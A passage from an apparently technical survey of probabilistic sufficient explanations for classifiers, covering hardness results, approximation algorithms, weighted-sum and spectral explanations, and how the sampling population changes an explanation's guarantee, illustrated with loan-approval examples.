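A tolerance doesn't help because the two situations differ greatly in their guarantees as well as in size. Suppose a fast algorithm could find a (δ, ε)-minimum sufficient reason for any tree, with a target of 50% and a tolerance of 20 percentage points. It would use a level between 30% and 70%. Where ten features give 75%, it would return at most ten features. In the other situation it would return at least 9,990, because even 25% takes that many. We could then quickly tell the two situations apart by the length of the answer, which the theorem rules out. With a small enough β, the same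 argument works for any target and tolerance that keep the level strictly between 0 and 1, such as a target of 95% and a tolerance of three points.

The proof for decision trees has to use a different idea from the one for circuits, because it is easy to tell whether a tree ever outputs yes. It starts from a puzzle made of clauses that all have the same number of variables, where a clause is satisfied if exactly one of its variables is 1. It is NP-hard to tell whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once, even if every puzzle is either fully satisfiable or has no assignment that satisfies more than half its clauses.

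Kozachinskiy turns the puzzle into a tree in three steps:

1. The tree reads a few selector features, whose random values pick a clause, and then reads the features for that clause. Naming a feature stands for giving its variable the value 0, and leaving it open stands for 1. The tree is more likely to give a yes if exactly one of the clause's features is open. It also gives an immediate yes when most selectors are 0, so an explanation that names selectors to steer towards an easy clause lowers its own guarantee. The best possible guarantee is 7/8 if the puzzle is solvable and slightly less if it isn't.
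2. A larger tree runs many copies of this one, each with its own features, and gives a yes if enough of the copies do. Repetition turns the slight difference into a large one, so the best guarantee is close to 1 for a solvable puzzle and close to 0 for the others.
3. Wherever this larger tree would give a no, a long chain of extra features gives it a second chance, and the answer becomes yes if all of them are 1. The instance has the value 1 for every feature, so its answer is yes. If the puzzle is solvable, naming some of the original features is enough. Otherwise the explanation has to name almost the whole chain.

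If the larger tree had only 20 features, the third step with β = 1/4 would add 279,841 more. Then either 20 features would be enough for an explanation with a guarantee of 75%, or an explanation with a guarantee of 25% would need at least 279,839.

The second step makes the tree very large, so the theorem needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, or about n^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. For n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10^30, while 2^n is about 10^301. Koriche and Bounia list the approximation problem for trees as NP-hard, which is a slightly stronger claim than Kozachinskiy proved.

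Accepting a guarantee below 100% can make explanations shorter, but it also makes the shortest one much harder to approximate. For strict reasons, the method of blocking leaves always finds an explanation within a logarithmic factor of the shortest length. For guarantees below 100%, any fast algorithm must sometimes return an explanation nearly d times as long as the shortest one, unless the assumption about SAT is false.

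### Measuring exceptions instead of the guarantee

Bounia and Koriche avoid this barrier by fixing the maximum number of features and looking for an explanation with few exceptions. They also restrict the search to features from a given strict reason. The problem remains NP-hard, but the number of exceptions changes more regularly than the guarantee as features are added. Adding a feature never increases the number of exceptions, and it removes no more exceptions from a longer explanation than from a shorter one contained in it. A function with this second property is called supermodular. In the small loan tree, the deposit removes three exceptions if it is named first and only one if it is named last.

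Among explanations of the same size, the one with the fewest exceptions also has the highest guarantee. One of their algorithms therefore starts from the strict reason and repeatedly drops the feature that adds the fewest exceptions. It keeps the result at each size and picks the one with the highest guarantee within the size limit. If the limit is one feature and the algorithm happens to drop the deposit first, it returns an empty explanation with a guarantee of 3/8, although the deposit alone would have given 1/2.

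The algorithm comes with a bound on this kind of loss. The share of exceptions is at most (e^p − 1)/p times the lowest possible, where p depends on how much the effect of a feature shrinks as the explanation gets longer. For the loan tree, p = 2 and the factor is about 3.2. (The paper states that p is always below 1, but its own example shows otherwise.)

The bound quickly becomes useless. If a tree approves an applicant only when five features are all 1, p is 15 and the factor is about 218,000, although the share of exceptions can never exceed 1. A second algorithm, which adds features instead of dropping them, has a smaller factor of p + 1 but may exceed the size limit. Bounia and Koriche's experiments support these algorithms better than the bounds do. The algorithms found accurate explanations efficiently and, unlike the solver method of Arenas and colleagues, could handle problems with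 many features.

### Explanations from a surrogate tree

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, drop the guarantee of a short explanation for every person. Their algorithm works for any classifier with binary features, including trees, under the uniform distribution. It explains a decision by the features on the person's path through a surrogate tree, which has limited depth and approximates the classifier. The whole surrogate could be too large to build, so the algorithm builds only that path.

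At each step, the algorithm selects the feature that most reduces the classifier's sensitivity to noise, which is the chance that the decision changes when each feature has a small probability of being redrawn at random. It then fixes that feature at the person's value and repeats up to the depth limit. Finally, it samples values for the remaining features to check the guarantee, and returns no explanation if the guarantee is too low.

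Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 0.25% of all inputs. At most one person in 20 can fall in a leaf where the disagreement exceeds 5%, because otherwise the overall disagreement would exceed 0.25%. Everyone else gets a guarantee of at least 95%, except for the 0.25% of people whom the surrogate classifies differently. The method therefore works for almost 95% of people.

Blanc and colleagues also show why the measure of noise is useful. Suppose the decision depends only on whether two features are equal. Naming either one alone leaves the guarantee at 50%, as naming an irrelevant feature would, so the search that Anchors uses has no basis for choosing between them and may add every irrelevant feature. But naming either of the two reduces the sensitivity to noise. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the chance of a changed decision falls from 9.5% to 5%.

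The length of these explanations depends on how many features a strict reason needs on average across all people, not on the total number of features. But the proven bound is far too large to be useful in practice. For an average of two features, a guarantee of 95% and success for 90% of people, the formulas in the proof give more than 10^67 features even with all constants set to 1. This result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the shortest explanation for one particular person. A customer could have a one-feature explanation and still get a much longer one, or be among the few who get none.

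### Explaining the average decision

Another way to avoid the barrier is to explain the classifier as a whole. Bassan and colleagues proved that adding features to an explanation never lowers its average guarantee over all inputs, and they use this to find subset-minimal explanations of the average decision. For trees with independent features, dropping features one at a time finds such an explanation in polynomial time, whereas the same task is hard for one person's decision.

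They find a similar contrast for neural networks and for ensembles of trees when the inputs come from a fixed data set. A fast algorithm can find subset-minimal explanations of the average decision. If the features are also independent, it can find an explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single decision, no fast algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size unless P = NP, even if the data set has only one row.

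The small loan tree shows why an explanation chosen for its average guarantee may not satisfy an applicant. The best pair of features to name is whether the application is joint and whether it includes a partner's payslip. This pair has an average guarantee of 87.5%, compared with 62.5% for each of the other two pairs. But for the joint applicant with a payslip and a deposit, its guarantee is 50%, because her approval also depends on the deposit.

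### Why trained trees are usually manageable

The hardness theorems are about the worst case, and the trees in their proofs are very different from those that lenders train. Kozachinskiy's trees have selectors, many copies of the same puzzle and an enormous chain of extra features, and the person whose decision is being explained has the value 1 for all of them. A learning algorithm is unlikely to produce such a tree. On the trained trees that Izza and colleagues tested, the dropping procedure with sampled guarantees took about two seconds or less on average, and the average size of its explanations was within 0.2 features of the solver's.

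Readers' preference for short lists also makes the search easier. With 50 features, only 20,876 explanations have at most three features, and a program can compute the guarantee of each one quickly. Allowing five features raises the number to about 2.4 million, still manageable for a small tree. But a picture with 784 pixels has more than two trillion explanations of size five. Arenas and colleagues note that their proofs make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this kind of growth for every tree.

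Good results on some trees don't mean the next one will be easy. In the rectangle experiment, the average time for a 95% guarantee rose from 1.4 seconds with 20 leaves to 33 seconds with 50, even though the pictures had only 25 pixels. A lender could run a solver with a time limit and fall back on the dropping procedure if the solver doesn't finish. The customer might then get a longer list than necessary, but the lender could still compute the list's exact guarantee and tell her.

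## Black-box models, where the number of features is fixed first

A lender may use a scoring model bought from another company as a black box. It can submit applications and see the answers, but it cannot sort the model's weights or follow the paths of a tree. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) reverse the trade-off for such models by having the user first choose the largest acceptable number of features, k. The method then looks for the explanation with the highest guarantee within that limit. Their work extends *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025), which covered only models that output a number, to classifiers.

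In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank approves an applicant whose credit history is shorter than ten years. A strict sufficient reason might have to name six features: her income, debt-to-income ratio, credit history, citizenship, time in her job and the age of her account. With a limit of two features, the explanation might name only an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who share these two features, the guarantee is 98%.

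Fixing the size does not make the exact problem easier. A fast method for finding the highest guarantee at each size could also find the minimum size for a 95% guarantee, by trying sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on until the guarantee reached 95%. So the hardness results for neural networks apply here too. If the form is short, a lender could try every set of at most k features, as with small trees. But one dataset in the experiments of Koriche and colleagues has 1,652 features, which gives about 100 trillion sets of five.

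### Weights instead of a list

To avoid trying every set, Koriche and colleagues replace the list of features with a weighted sum. Each feature has the value 1 if it is true of a person and −1 if not. An explanation gives a weight to at most k features. It must also satisfy a requirement they call anchoring, which is that the sum equals the model's output for the person whose decision it explains.

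Suppose a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. She has a low debt-to-income ratio but a credit history shorter than ten years. An explanation with k = 2 could give a weight of −0.03 to "low debt ratio" and −0.11 to "at least ten years of credit history". The second feature is false for her, so its weight changes sign and the sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08. She learns that her low debt took three percentage points off the rate and her short history added eleven, which a plain list of the two features would not tell her.

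The same weights would give a customer with low debt and a long history an absurd rate of −14%. The explanation can include a constant to prevent this, but the constant counts as one of the k weights. With k = 3, a constant of 7 points and weights of −1 and −2 points still add up to 8% for the original customer, but her short history now adds only two points. The customer with the long history gets a believable 4%. Anchoring alone therefore doesn't determine how much each feature mattered, which also depends on how well the sum matches the model's outputs for other people.

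Every list of features can be written as a weighted sum. For the approved loan applicant, the model's output is 1, and a weight of 1/2 on each of her two features gives a sum of 1 only for people who have both. With other weights, the sum can equal 1 for more people. If an applicant has three features with weights of 1, 1 and −1, her sum is 1, but someone who has only the first feature or only the second also gets 1. Fitted weights have many decimal places and rarely cancel exactly like this, so in practice the explanation usually covers the same people as the list of its features.

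### Relevance error and fidelity error

Write f for the model, x for the person, w for the weights and w·z for the weighted sum of another person z. Koriche and colleagues measure an explanation in two ways:

relevance error = average of (f(z) − f(x))² / 4 over the people z with w·z = w·x

fidelity error = average of (w·z − f(z))² / 4 over all people z

For a classifier that outputs 1 or −1, the squared difference in the first line is either 0 or 4. The relevance error is then the share of covered people who get the other decision, which is 1 minus the guarantee. The fidelity error measures how closely the sum matches the model for everyone, including people the explanation doesn't cover. It is much easier to minimize because it is an ordinary average of squared errors over a sample.

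The people z are random variations of x. Each feature independently keeps its value from x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where the user chooses σ. Setting σ = 0 gives the uniform distribution, and larger values keep the samples closer to x.

A low fidelity error ensures a low relevance error, for the following reason. With at most k weights, the chance that a random person shares all the weighted features with x is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and the explanation covers everyone who does. For each covered person, the sum equals f(x) because of anchoring, so the two errors count the same squared difference. The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the chance of being covered, and so

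relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The table shows the factor for k = 4 and how small the fidelity error must be for the bound to guarantee 91%.

| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Factor for k = 4 | Fidelity error needed for 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.5 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 | 0.074 |

At σ = 0 the bound gives no guarantee unless the fidelity error is below 1/16, and few classifiers are that close to a sum of four terms. For example, a lender might approve an applicant exactly when she has both a high income and low debt. Naming both features gives a guarantee of 100%. The best anchored sum gives each feature a weight of 1/2, which matches the lender for people with both features or neither but equals 0 for people with only one. Its fidelity error under the uniform distribution is 1/8, and the factor for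 k = 2 is 4, so the bound guarantees only 50%. At σ = 3 the same explanation has a fidelity error of 0.023, and the bound guarantees 97.5%.

The bound is tight at σ = 3 partly because the question has become easier. If the form has 20 features, 38% of the random people are exact copies of the applicant, and most of the others differ from her in one or two features. A 97.5% guarantee among near-copies is much weaker than one among all applicants who share two features with her.

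### Two ways to find the weights

Both methods that Koriche and colleagues propose generate random variations of the person's data, run the model on them, and search for the anchored sum with the lowest fidelity error on this sample.

The first method uses integer programming, in which a solver optimizes a quantity while some variables must be whole numbers. Each feature has a switch that is 0 or 1. A feature can have a weight only if its switch is 1, and at most k switches can be 1. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no other explanation within these limits fits the sample better. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

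The second method, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the model's whole output on the constant and no weight on any feature. It then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error, and replaces the result with the nearest anchored sum with at most k weights. Each repetition is fast, but the final sum may not be the best. The proven bound on the loss is too large to be useful in practice. For k = 4 and σ = 0, it multiplies the lowest possible error on the sample by 325, not counting the factor of 16 from the table. Koriche and colleagues describe the bound's value as mainly qualitative.

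### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

They tested both methods on neural networks trained on 16 datasets from the public repository OpenML, eight for classification and eight for predicting a number. For each dataset they explained ten outputs, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. They compared the results with LIME and with MAPLE, which also fits a weighted sum but uses a random forest to determine which examples count as similar.

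MAPLE doesn't limit the number of weights, and on the largest dataset it used 598 on average. LIME kept to five, but its sum failed to match the model's output in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than 1, which normally means that the sum pointed to the opposite decision. For the classifiers, the average relevance errors correspond to these guarantees:

| Data set | Yes-or-no features | Thresholding | Integer programming | LIME |
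|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| COMPAS | 20 | 94.3% | 93.0% | 86.3% |
| Postoperative | 23 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| Heart Disease | 37 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Adult | 42 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Nomao | 149 | 77.2% | 77.5% | 59.5% |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 81.0% | 80.4% | 74.3% |
| Musk | 644 | 89.7% | 89.8% | 86.7% |

Five weights gave 99% on Credit Approval but only 77% on Nomao. Results also varied a lot between people. On COMPAS, the standard deviation for integer programming was 13 percentage points, so ten cases are too few to settle the comparison on any one dataset. But LIME had a higher relevance error than integer programming on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The differences were smaller for models that predict a number. On California Housing, outputs for covered cases typically differed from the explained case's output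 by 13% of the full range with the new methods and 15% with LIME.

LIME often had the lower fidelity error because it doesn't have to match the model's output for the person. More data did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

Thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds on average on every dataset. The integer-programming solver proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 features, but in only two of the 60 cases with 149 or more. In these larger cases, it usually reached the two-minute time limit, and its explanations were no better than those from thresholding.

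The bound was of little use in these tests. On Adult, with k = 5, the fidelity error of 0.152 and the factor of 4.8 give a guarantee of only 27%, while the measured guarantee was about 91%. The bound calculated from the average fidelity error is no higher than about 50% on any of the eight classification datasets. A lender should therefore use the fidelity error to find an explanation and then measure the guarantee directly. If the weights don't cancel, the lender can keep the named features fixed and vary the rest.

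Koriche and colleagues did not test Anchors, because it returns a list rather than a weighted sum. But when the weights don't cancel, the guarantee depends only on which features have a weight, so a method that searches directly for the best five features might do as well or better.

Also, k limits the number of yes-or-no features, which are not always what a customer would count. The researchers split most numerical attributes, such as age, into four bands with one feature each, so an explanation could use two of its five weights for age. They leave explanations that limit the number of whole attributes instead to future work.

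### One list for the whole model

A limit on the number of features can also apply to an explanation of the whole model, which a regulator might want. Koriche and Bounia look for the set of at most k features with the highest average guarantee.

Their method rests on the fact that any classifier with outputs 1 and −1 can be written as a sum of terms. If the features are binary and uniformly distributed, each term is a coefficient times a product of some of the features, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The average guarantee of a set K is then

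(1 + sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in K) / 2.

The small loan tree has eight terms. The product of "joint" and "payslip" has a coefficient of 3/4, and the other seven terms, including the constant, have coefficients of 1/4 or −1/4. For the pair {joint, payslip}, the squared coefficients of the terms that use only these features, including the constant, add up to 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4, which gives the pair its average guarantee of 87.5%. For either of the other pairs, the sum is only 1/4.

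A greedy method adds whichever feature raises the average guarantee most. Here each of the three features alone gives 56.25%, so the method has no basis for choosing the first. If it picks the deposit, it can only reach 62.5% with its second feature. The large coefficient of the product identifies the right pair immediately.

The method is called spectral because mathematicians call the set of coefficients a spectrum. It works in three steps:

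1. Find the large coefficients. The method divides the terms into groups, estimates the total of the squared coefficients in each group by querying the model, discards groups with a small total and subdivides the rest.
2. Keep only the features that contribute enough to the terms with at most k features.
3. Try every set of at most k of the remaining features and return the best one.

The average guarantee of the result is within a chosen margin of the best possible, with a probability that the user chooses. In the experiments, the margin was 35 percentage points and the probability was 90%. This is a weak requirement, since naming no features already gives an average guarantee of at least 50%. On four of the nine real datasets, even the best five features give less than 85%, so an empty list would have been within the margin.

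The actual results were much better. Koriche and Bounia ran both methods on neural networks for the nine datasets, with k from 1 to 5 and six runs for each combination. The spectral method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method found it in 211. However, the greedy method was never more than 1.8 percentage points below the best. It also took a fraction of a second, while the spectral method took 4 to 41 minutes for k = 5. The greedy method may therefore be good enough for most lenders' models.

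The spectral method is clearly better when features matter only in combination. In one artificial test, the classifier outputs yes for every case with a decoy feature and classifies the other cases by the parity of some hidden features. The spectral method found the decoy and all the hidden features in every run. With two or more hidden features, the greedy method stopped at an average guarantee of 75% in 28 of 30 runs, because no single hidden feature improved on the decoy.

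On the German credit data, the best three features are the status of the checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months and whether savings are below 100. Their average guarantee is 75%, and the best five features reach 78%. In the random-forest experiments on the same data, about three features gave an average guarantee of 97%. The method could choose different features for each person in those experiments, but this explains only part of the gap because the models and the sampling also differed. On COMPAS, two of the best three features are "over 31" and "under 25". Because the method treats all features as independent, the average includes impossible cases in which both are true.

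### What a customer learns from each kind of limit

Suppose one bank promises explanations of at most four features and reports a guarantee of 91%, while another guarantees at least 95%, however many features that takes. The first bank's customer knows that her explanation will be quick to read, and that about nine in a hundred applicants who match it get a different decision. She doesn't know whether a fifth feature would have raised the guarantee to 92% or to 99%. The second bank's customer knows that at most five in a hundred matching applicants get a different decision, but her explanation could have two features or twenty.

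Some applicants' decisions are easier to explain than others, so the percentage varies at the first bank and the length of the explanation varies at the second. The two constructed linear models are extreme cases. With a limit of four features, the model with one heavy feature and 999 light ones allows a guarantee above 99.9999%, while the model with a hundred light features allows 65.8%. For a 95% guarantee, the first model needs one feature and the second needs 16. A customer who receives 16 features can at least see that no short list explains her refusal.

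This makes it more dangerous for the first bank to leave out the percentage. Without it, customers can't tell four features with a guarantee of 66% from four with a guarantee of 99%. If the second bank leaves it out, its customers may think there are no exceptions, but every list still meets the same standard. A bank that prefers short lists could reduce the problem by also setting a minimum guarantee, for example by adding features whenever four give less than 80%.

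Either bank should also report what percentage of applicants it refuses overall. If it refuses 88%, a four-feature explanation with a guarantee of 91% adds only three percentage points to the confidence a customer could have had from the refusal rate alone, compared with 61 points if it refuses 30%.

The bank could also leave the choice to the customer. *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Bounia, 2026) proposes an algorithm that lists the best compromises. It leaves out any explanation if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. Besides size and guarantee, the criteria can include the user's preferences, such as a preference for features she can change. With size and guarantee alone, the applicant approved by the five-feature credit score would have three options: her home, with a 50% guarantee; her home and payment record, with 87.5%; or her home,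 payment record and job, with certainty.

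## The same explanation for a different population of applicants

For the five-feature credit score, an explanation that names the approved applicant's home and payment record has an 87.5% guarantee. That figure applies to an imaginary population in which half the people have a savings account, half have a permanent job and half have moved recently. Among real applicants, the same explanation could be right much less often, and a different pair of features could be better to name.

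### Two populations, two rankings

The score gives 5 points for owning a home, 1 for a savings account, −3 for a missed payment, 2 for a permanent job and −1 for a recent move. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. Only the home, the job and the recent move apply to the applicant.

If the explanation includes her home and payment record, everyone who matches starts with 5 points. The model refuses only those who have moved recently and have neither savings nor a permanent job. Under the uniform distribution, they make up 1/8 of the matching applicants, so the guarantee is 7/8.

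If the explanation includes her home and job instead, everyone who matches her on both starts with 7 points. The model approves everyone in this group who has never missed a payment. It also approves those who have missed one but have savings and haven't moved, since they end up with exactly 5 points. The guarantee is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

Now suppose the lender mostly serves seasonal workers. Only 10% have savings, 10% have missed a payment, 10% have a permanent job and 90% have moved recently, all independently. The two guarantees become

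home and payment record: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1%

home and job: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 90.1%.

The next table adds a third population, made up of near-copies of the applicant. It uses the local sampling of Koriche and colleagues with σ = 2, so each open feature has a 12% chance of differing from hers.

| Features named | Uniform | Seasonal workers | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 50% | 24.4% | 80.1% |
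| home, payment record | 87.5% | 27.1% | 90.8% |
| home, job | 62.5% | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| home, payment record, job | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last row is the same everywhere. A strict sufficient reason holds for every completion, so it holds in every population.

Choosing features by score fails for the seasonal workers because the scores don't reflect how likely each change is. The payment record has a higher score than the job, but few of these people have missed a payment and most have no permanent job. This method takes three features to reach a 90% guarantee, although the home and the job are enough. It still works among near-copies, where all changes are equally likely.

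Multiplying each score by the probability of a change would fix this example, but not every case. It fails for a model with weights (3, 2), a threshold of 3 and an instance with both features, if the first feature is missing in 30% of people and the second in 90%. The expected losses are 0.9 and 1.8 points, so the explanation would name the second feature, which gives a guarantee of 70%. Naming the first feature gives 100%, because its 3 points are enough to reach the threshold.

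Dropping features one at a time is more robust. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that it gives subset-minimal explanations of linear models, even when the probabilities are unequal. For the seasonal workers and a 90% target, the procedure can drop the savings account and the recent move. It must then keep the job, but it can drop the payment record. This leaves the home and the job, the pair that the sorted list missed.

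### Features that go together

The theorem requires independence, but real applicants' features are related. Suppose that, among homeowners with a clean payment record, half have savings, half have a permanent job and half have moved recently. The guarantee for an explanation that names the home and payment record could still be anything from 50% to 100%. It is 50% if the people who moved are exactly those with neither savings nor a job, and 100% if everyone who moved has at least one of the two.

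A small example shows how the theorem can fail. A lender approves everyone with a permanent job and ignores everything else. It has ten applicants:

- Seven have neither a car nor a pet, and all seven have jobs.
- One has both a car and a pet, and has a job.
- One has only a car and one has only a pet, and neither has a job.

For the applicant with both a car and a pet, an explanation that names both features has a guarantee of 100%, because no other applicant has both. Naming only one of them gives 50%, and naming nothing gives 80%. With a target of 80%, the explanation with two features is locally minimal, even though the lender never looks at either feature and the empty explanation is also valid. When features are independent, a locally minimal explanation cannot include features the model ignores, because they have no effect on the guarantee.

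### When most people get the same decision

If a lender refuses 95% of the population used for sampling, the empty explanation, which names no features, already has a guarantee of 95%. A refused applicant who asks for a 95% explanation could correctly receive it. Explanations for approved applicants start from a guarantee of only 5%.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction*, a tutorial for the company's version of Anchors, shows this on the adult data set, where about three quarters of people earn $50,000 or less. For one person predicted to be in that group, being separated and female was enough for a guarantee of 95%. For a person predicted to earn more, the program found no explanation that reached 95%. Its best attempt had seven conditions, including "husband", "married" and "male", and reached 71%.

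Most of the rows used to fill in the open features come from low earners, so the completions are more likely to be predicted low-income. A long explanation can be a sign of this problem, but Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that explanations also become long when a person is close to the boundary between two decisions.

The high earner's explanation looks much worse than the low earner's when judged by its guarantee, 71% against 95%, but the difference is less clear once base rates are considered. About 25% of people are high earners, so his guarantee is almost three times his base rate, while hers is only 1.3 times her base rate of 75%. However, her explanation removes a larger share of the exceptions, 80% compared with 61%. A lender that wants to correct for base rates therefore has to decide which of these measures to use.

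Two useful candidates come from Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They treat an explanation as a test that predicts the decision, so the guarantee is the test's precision. They also measure its recall, the share of people with that decision who match the explanation, and mention the true negative rate, the share of people with the other decision who don't match. Suppose a lender refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants:

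| Explanation of a refusal | Refused, match | Approved, match | Guarantee | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 950 | 50 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| born in the first half of the year | 475 | 25 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| missed a payment | 300 | 3 | 99% | 32% | 94% |

The guarantee is nearly the same for the missed payment and the irrelevant birthday. The other two columns show the difference. 32% of refused applicants have missed a payment, compared with only 6% of approved ones, so refused applicants are about five times as likely to have missed one. For the birthday, the ratio is 1. This ratio does not depend on the share of applicants the lender refuses, but the guarantee does. If the lender refused only 30% of applicants and the two percentages stayed the same, the guarantee for the missed payment would be 69% instead of 99%.

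Seldon suggests balancing the data so that both decisions are equally common. This makes it easier to find explanations for the rarer decision but changes what the guarantee means. If the tutorial's figures were shares of the real people who match each explanation, giving high earners three times the weight would raise the 71% to about 88% and lower the 95% to about 86%, with no change in the model or in anyone's income. A lender could use balanced data to choose the features and then measure the guarantee on its actual applicants.

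### Learning the population from data

In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) fill in the features that an explanation doesn't name with values that are realistic given the ones it does. They first train a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how the features occur together in the data. If an explanation names a permanent job, for example, the circuit can generate realistic values for the other features of people who have one.

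Computing the guarantee under such a distribution is hard even for simple models, so Wang and colleagues search for explanations with a high expected prediction, which is the classifier's average confidence in the decision over all completions. For forests of decision trees, they average the confidence on a logarithmic scale, which is fast to compute exactly. Their search starts with no features and adds one at a time. At each size it keeps a fixed number of the best candidates, breaking ties in expected prediction in favor of the explanation that matches more people.

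A high expected prediction ensures a high guarantee. Write T for the confidence needed for the decision, U for the highest confidence any completion can reach and EP for the average. Completions with the other decision have a confidence below T, and the rest have at most U, so

guarantee > (EP − T) / (U − T).

With T = 50% and U = 100%, an average confidence of 97.5% ensures that the guarantee is above 95%. But the explanation with the highest average does not always have the highest guarantee. If half of an explanation's completions have a confidence of 99% and half have 49%, its average is 74% and its guarantee is 50%. An explanation whose completions all have 70% confidence has a lower average but a guarantee of 100%.

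Wang and colleagues tested the method on a forest that distinguishes handwritten threes from fives. They ran Anchors on 50 images with a target of 95%, but the average guarantee under the learned distribution was only 66%. Their own explanations reached 86% with the same number of pixels and 99% with ten pixels.

On the adult data, with 11 features, Anchors did much better. Its explanations had 2.0 features on average and a guarantee of 98%, slightly better than the 97% that the new method reached with 2.2 features. A guarantee of 100% took 4.3 features, while the new method reached an average of 88% with one feature, 95% with two and 98% with three. So even with a realistic population, accepting a slightly lower guarantee halved the length of the explanations.

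The comparison favors the new method because it chose its explanations using the same distribution later used to evaluate them, while Anchors targeted 95% in a different population. Izza and colleagues' first tests of Anchors, on decision trees, had a similar mismatch. Both results show that a guarantee can weaken considerably when the population changes, but neither shows which population is right.

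### The case for simple sampling

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Uniform sampling is true to the model because it tests how the classifier responds to every combination of features, including those that rarely or never occur. This can be useful, as in the example of the car and the pet, where a realistic population led to an explanation with two features the lender ignores. Uniform sampling would have led to an explanation based on the job.

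Unrealistic inputs can also reveal classifier behavior that realistic ones would miss. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) kept part of a photograph of a zebra and replaced the rest with random other pictures. The resulting images looked nothing like real photographs, but the classifier still labeled about 95% of them "zebra". This showed that it could apply the label without four legs or a head in the image. Few ordinary photographs show a zebra without its head, so realistic sampling would probably have missed this.

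Uniform sampling also gives more weight to rare kinds of applicants. For the seasonal workers, an explanation that names the home and the job has a guarantee of 90.1%. But one in ten of the workers who match it have missed a payment, and the model refuses 99% of them, so the explanation would mislead almost anyone in that group who relied on it. Under the uniform distribution, the group makes up half of the matching population and the guarantee is only 62.5%, which makes the risk much clearer. A lender could also make the risk clear by reporting the guarantee separately for important groups.

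The uniform distribution is also simpler, because a lender can use it without collecting any data and anyone with access to the model can check the result. Readers may find simple sampling easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. It reports that analysts found the version that samples every missing feature independently the clearest, even though it produces many unrealistic inputs. This evidence is only indirect, because Shapley values are not sufficient reasons and people can find an explanation clear without understanding the population behind it.

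Realistic sampling is also difficult to do well. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) warns that a model of the data has to be very precise to keep explanations from depending on how the classifier treats unrealistic inputs. Bassan and colleagues note that approximating the true distribution is often infeasible, and that a fixed data set can replace it. But the more features an explanation has, the fewer people in the data set match it. If a lender has 10,000 past applicants and the features are independent and evenly split, about ten people match an explanation with ten features, and on average fewer than one matches an explanation with 14. If the customer is the only match, the guarantee is 100% but gives her no useful information.

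The choice can also matter for ordinary data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared two ways of sampling when ranking the features behind a random forest's predictions. One ignored the relationships between features, and the other drew values from similar people. On the adult data, the two methods agreed on an average of only about two of the three most important features. The test covered 20 people and measured feature importance rather than guarantees, but a list of three features for a loan applicant could plausibly change as much.

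### Tolerance and the wrong population

A tolerance ε limits the error from approximating the guarantee, but not the error from using the wrong population. For a linear model, a lender can easily reduce ε to 0.1 percentage points. Switching from the uniform population to the seasonal workers changes the guarantee for the home and payment record by 60 points, about 600 times that tolerance.

Much smaller mistakes about the population also change the guarantee. Suppose the lender's estimates for the seasonal workers are each off by two percentage points, so that 12% have savings, 12% have a permanent job and 88% have moved. The guarantee for the home and payment record is then 31.9% instead of 27.1%, a difference of almost five points.

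If the lender estimates the three percentages from 1,000 past applicants, the guarantee has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 177,000 applicants, even if the features are independent. Generating more random completions does not reduce the error, because they all come from the same estimates.

A guarantee can also change when the population changes, however many records the lender has. If the share of workers with permanent jobs rises from 10% to 20%, the guarantee for the explanation that names the home and payment record rises from 27.1% to 35.2%. The guarantee for the explanation that names the home and job stays at 90.1%, because that explanation fixes the job. When features are independent, an explanation's guarantee depends only on how common the values of the unnamed features are, so a lender can make it more stable by naming the features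 whose frequency is uncertain. The lender should also tell the customer which population the percentage describes, such as everyone who applied in the past year.

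## One refused loan, explained for the customer and for the lender

With the algorithm for linear models, a customer who wants a short explanation can use the tolerance to accept slightly less than the target guarantee, while a lender that must not overstate its case can use it to aim slightly higher. The two can therefore get different explanations for the same refusal.

The five-feature credit score refuses an applicant who owns a home (5 points) but has missed a payment (−3 points). She has no savings account or permanent job, and she has not moved recently. Her total is 2, three points below the threshold of 5.

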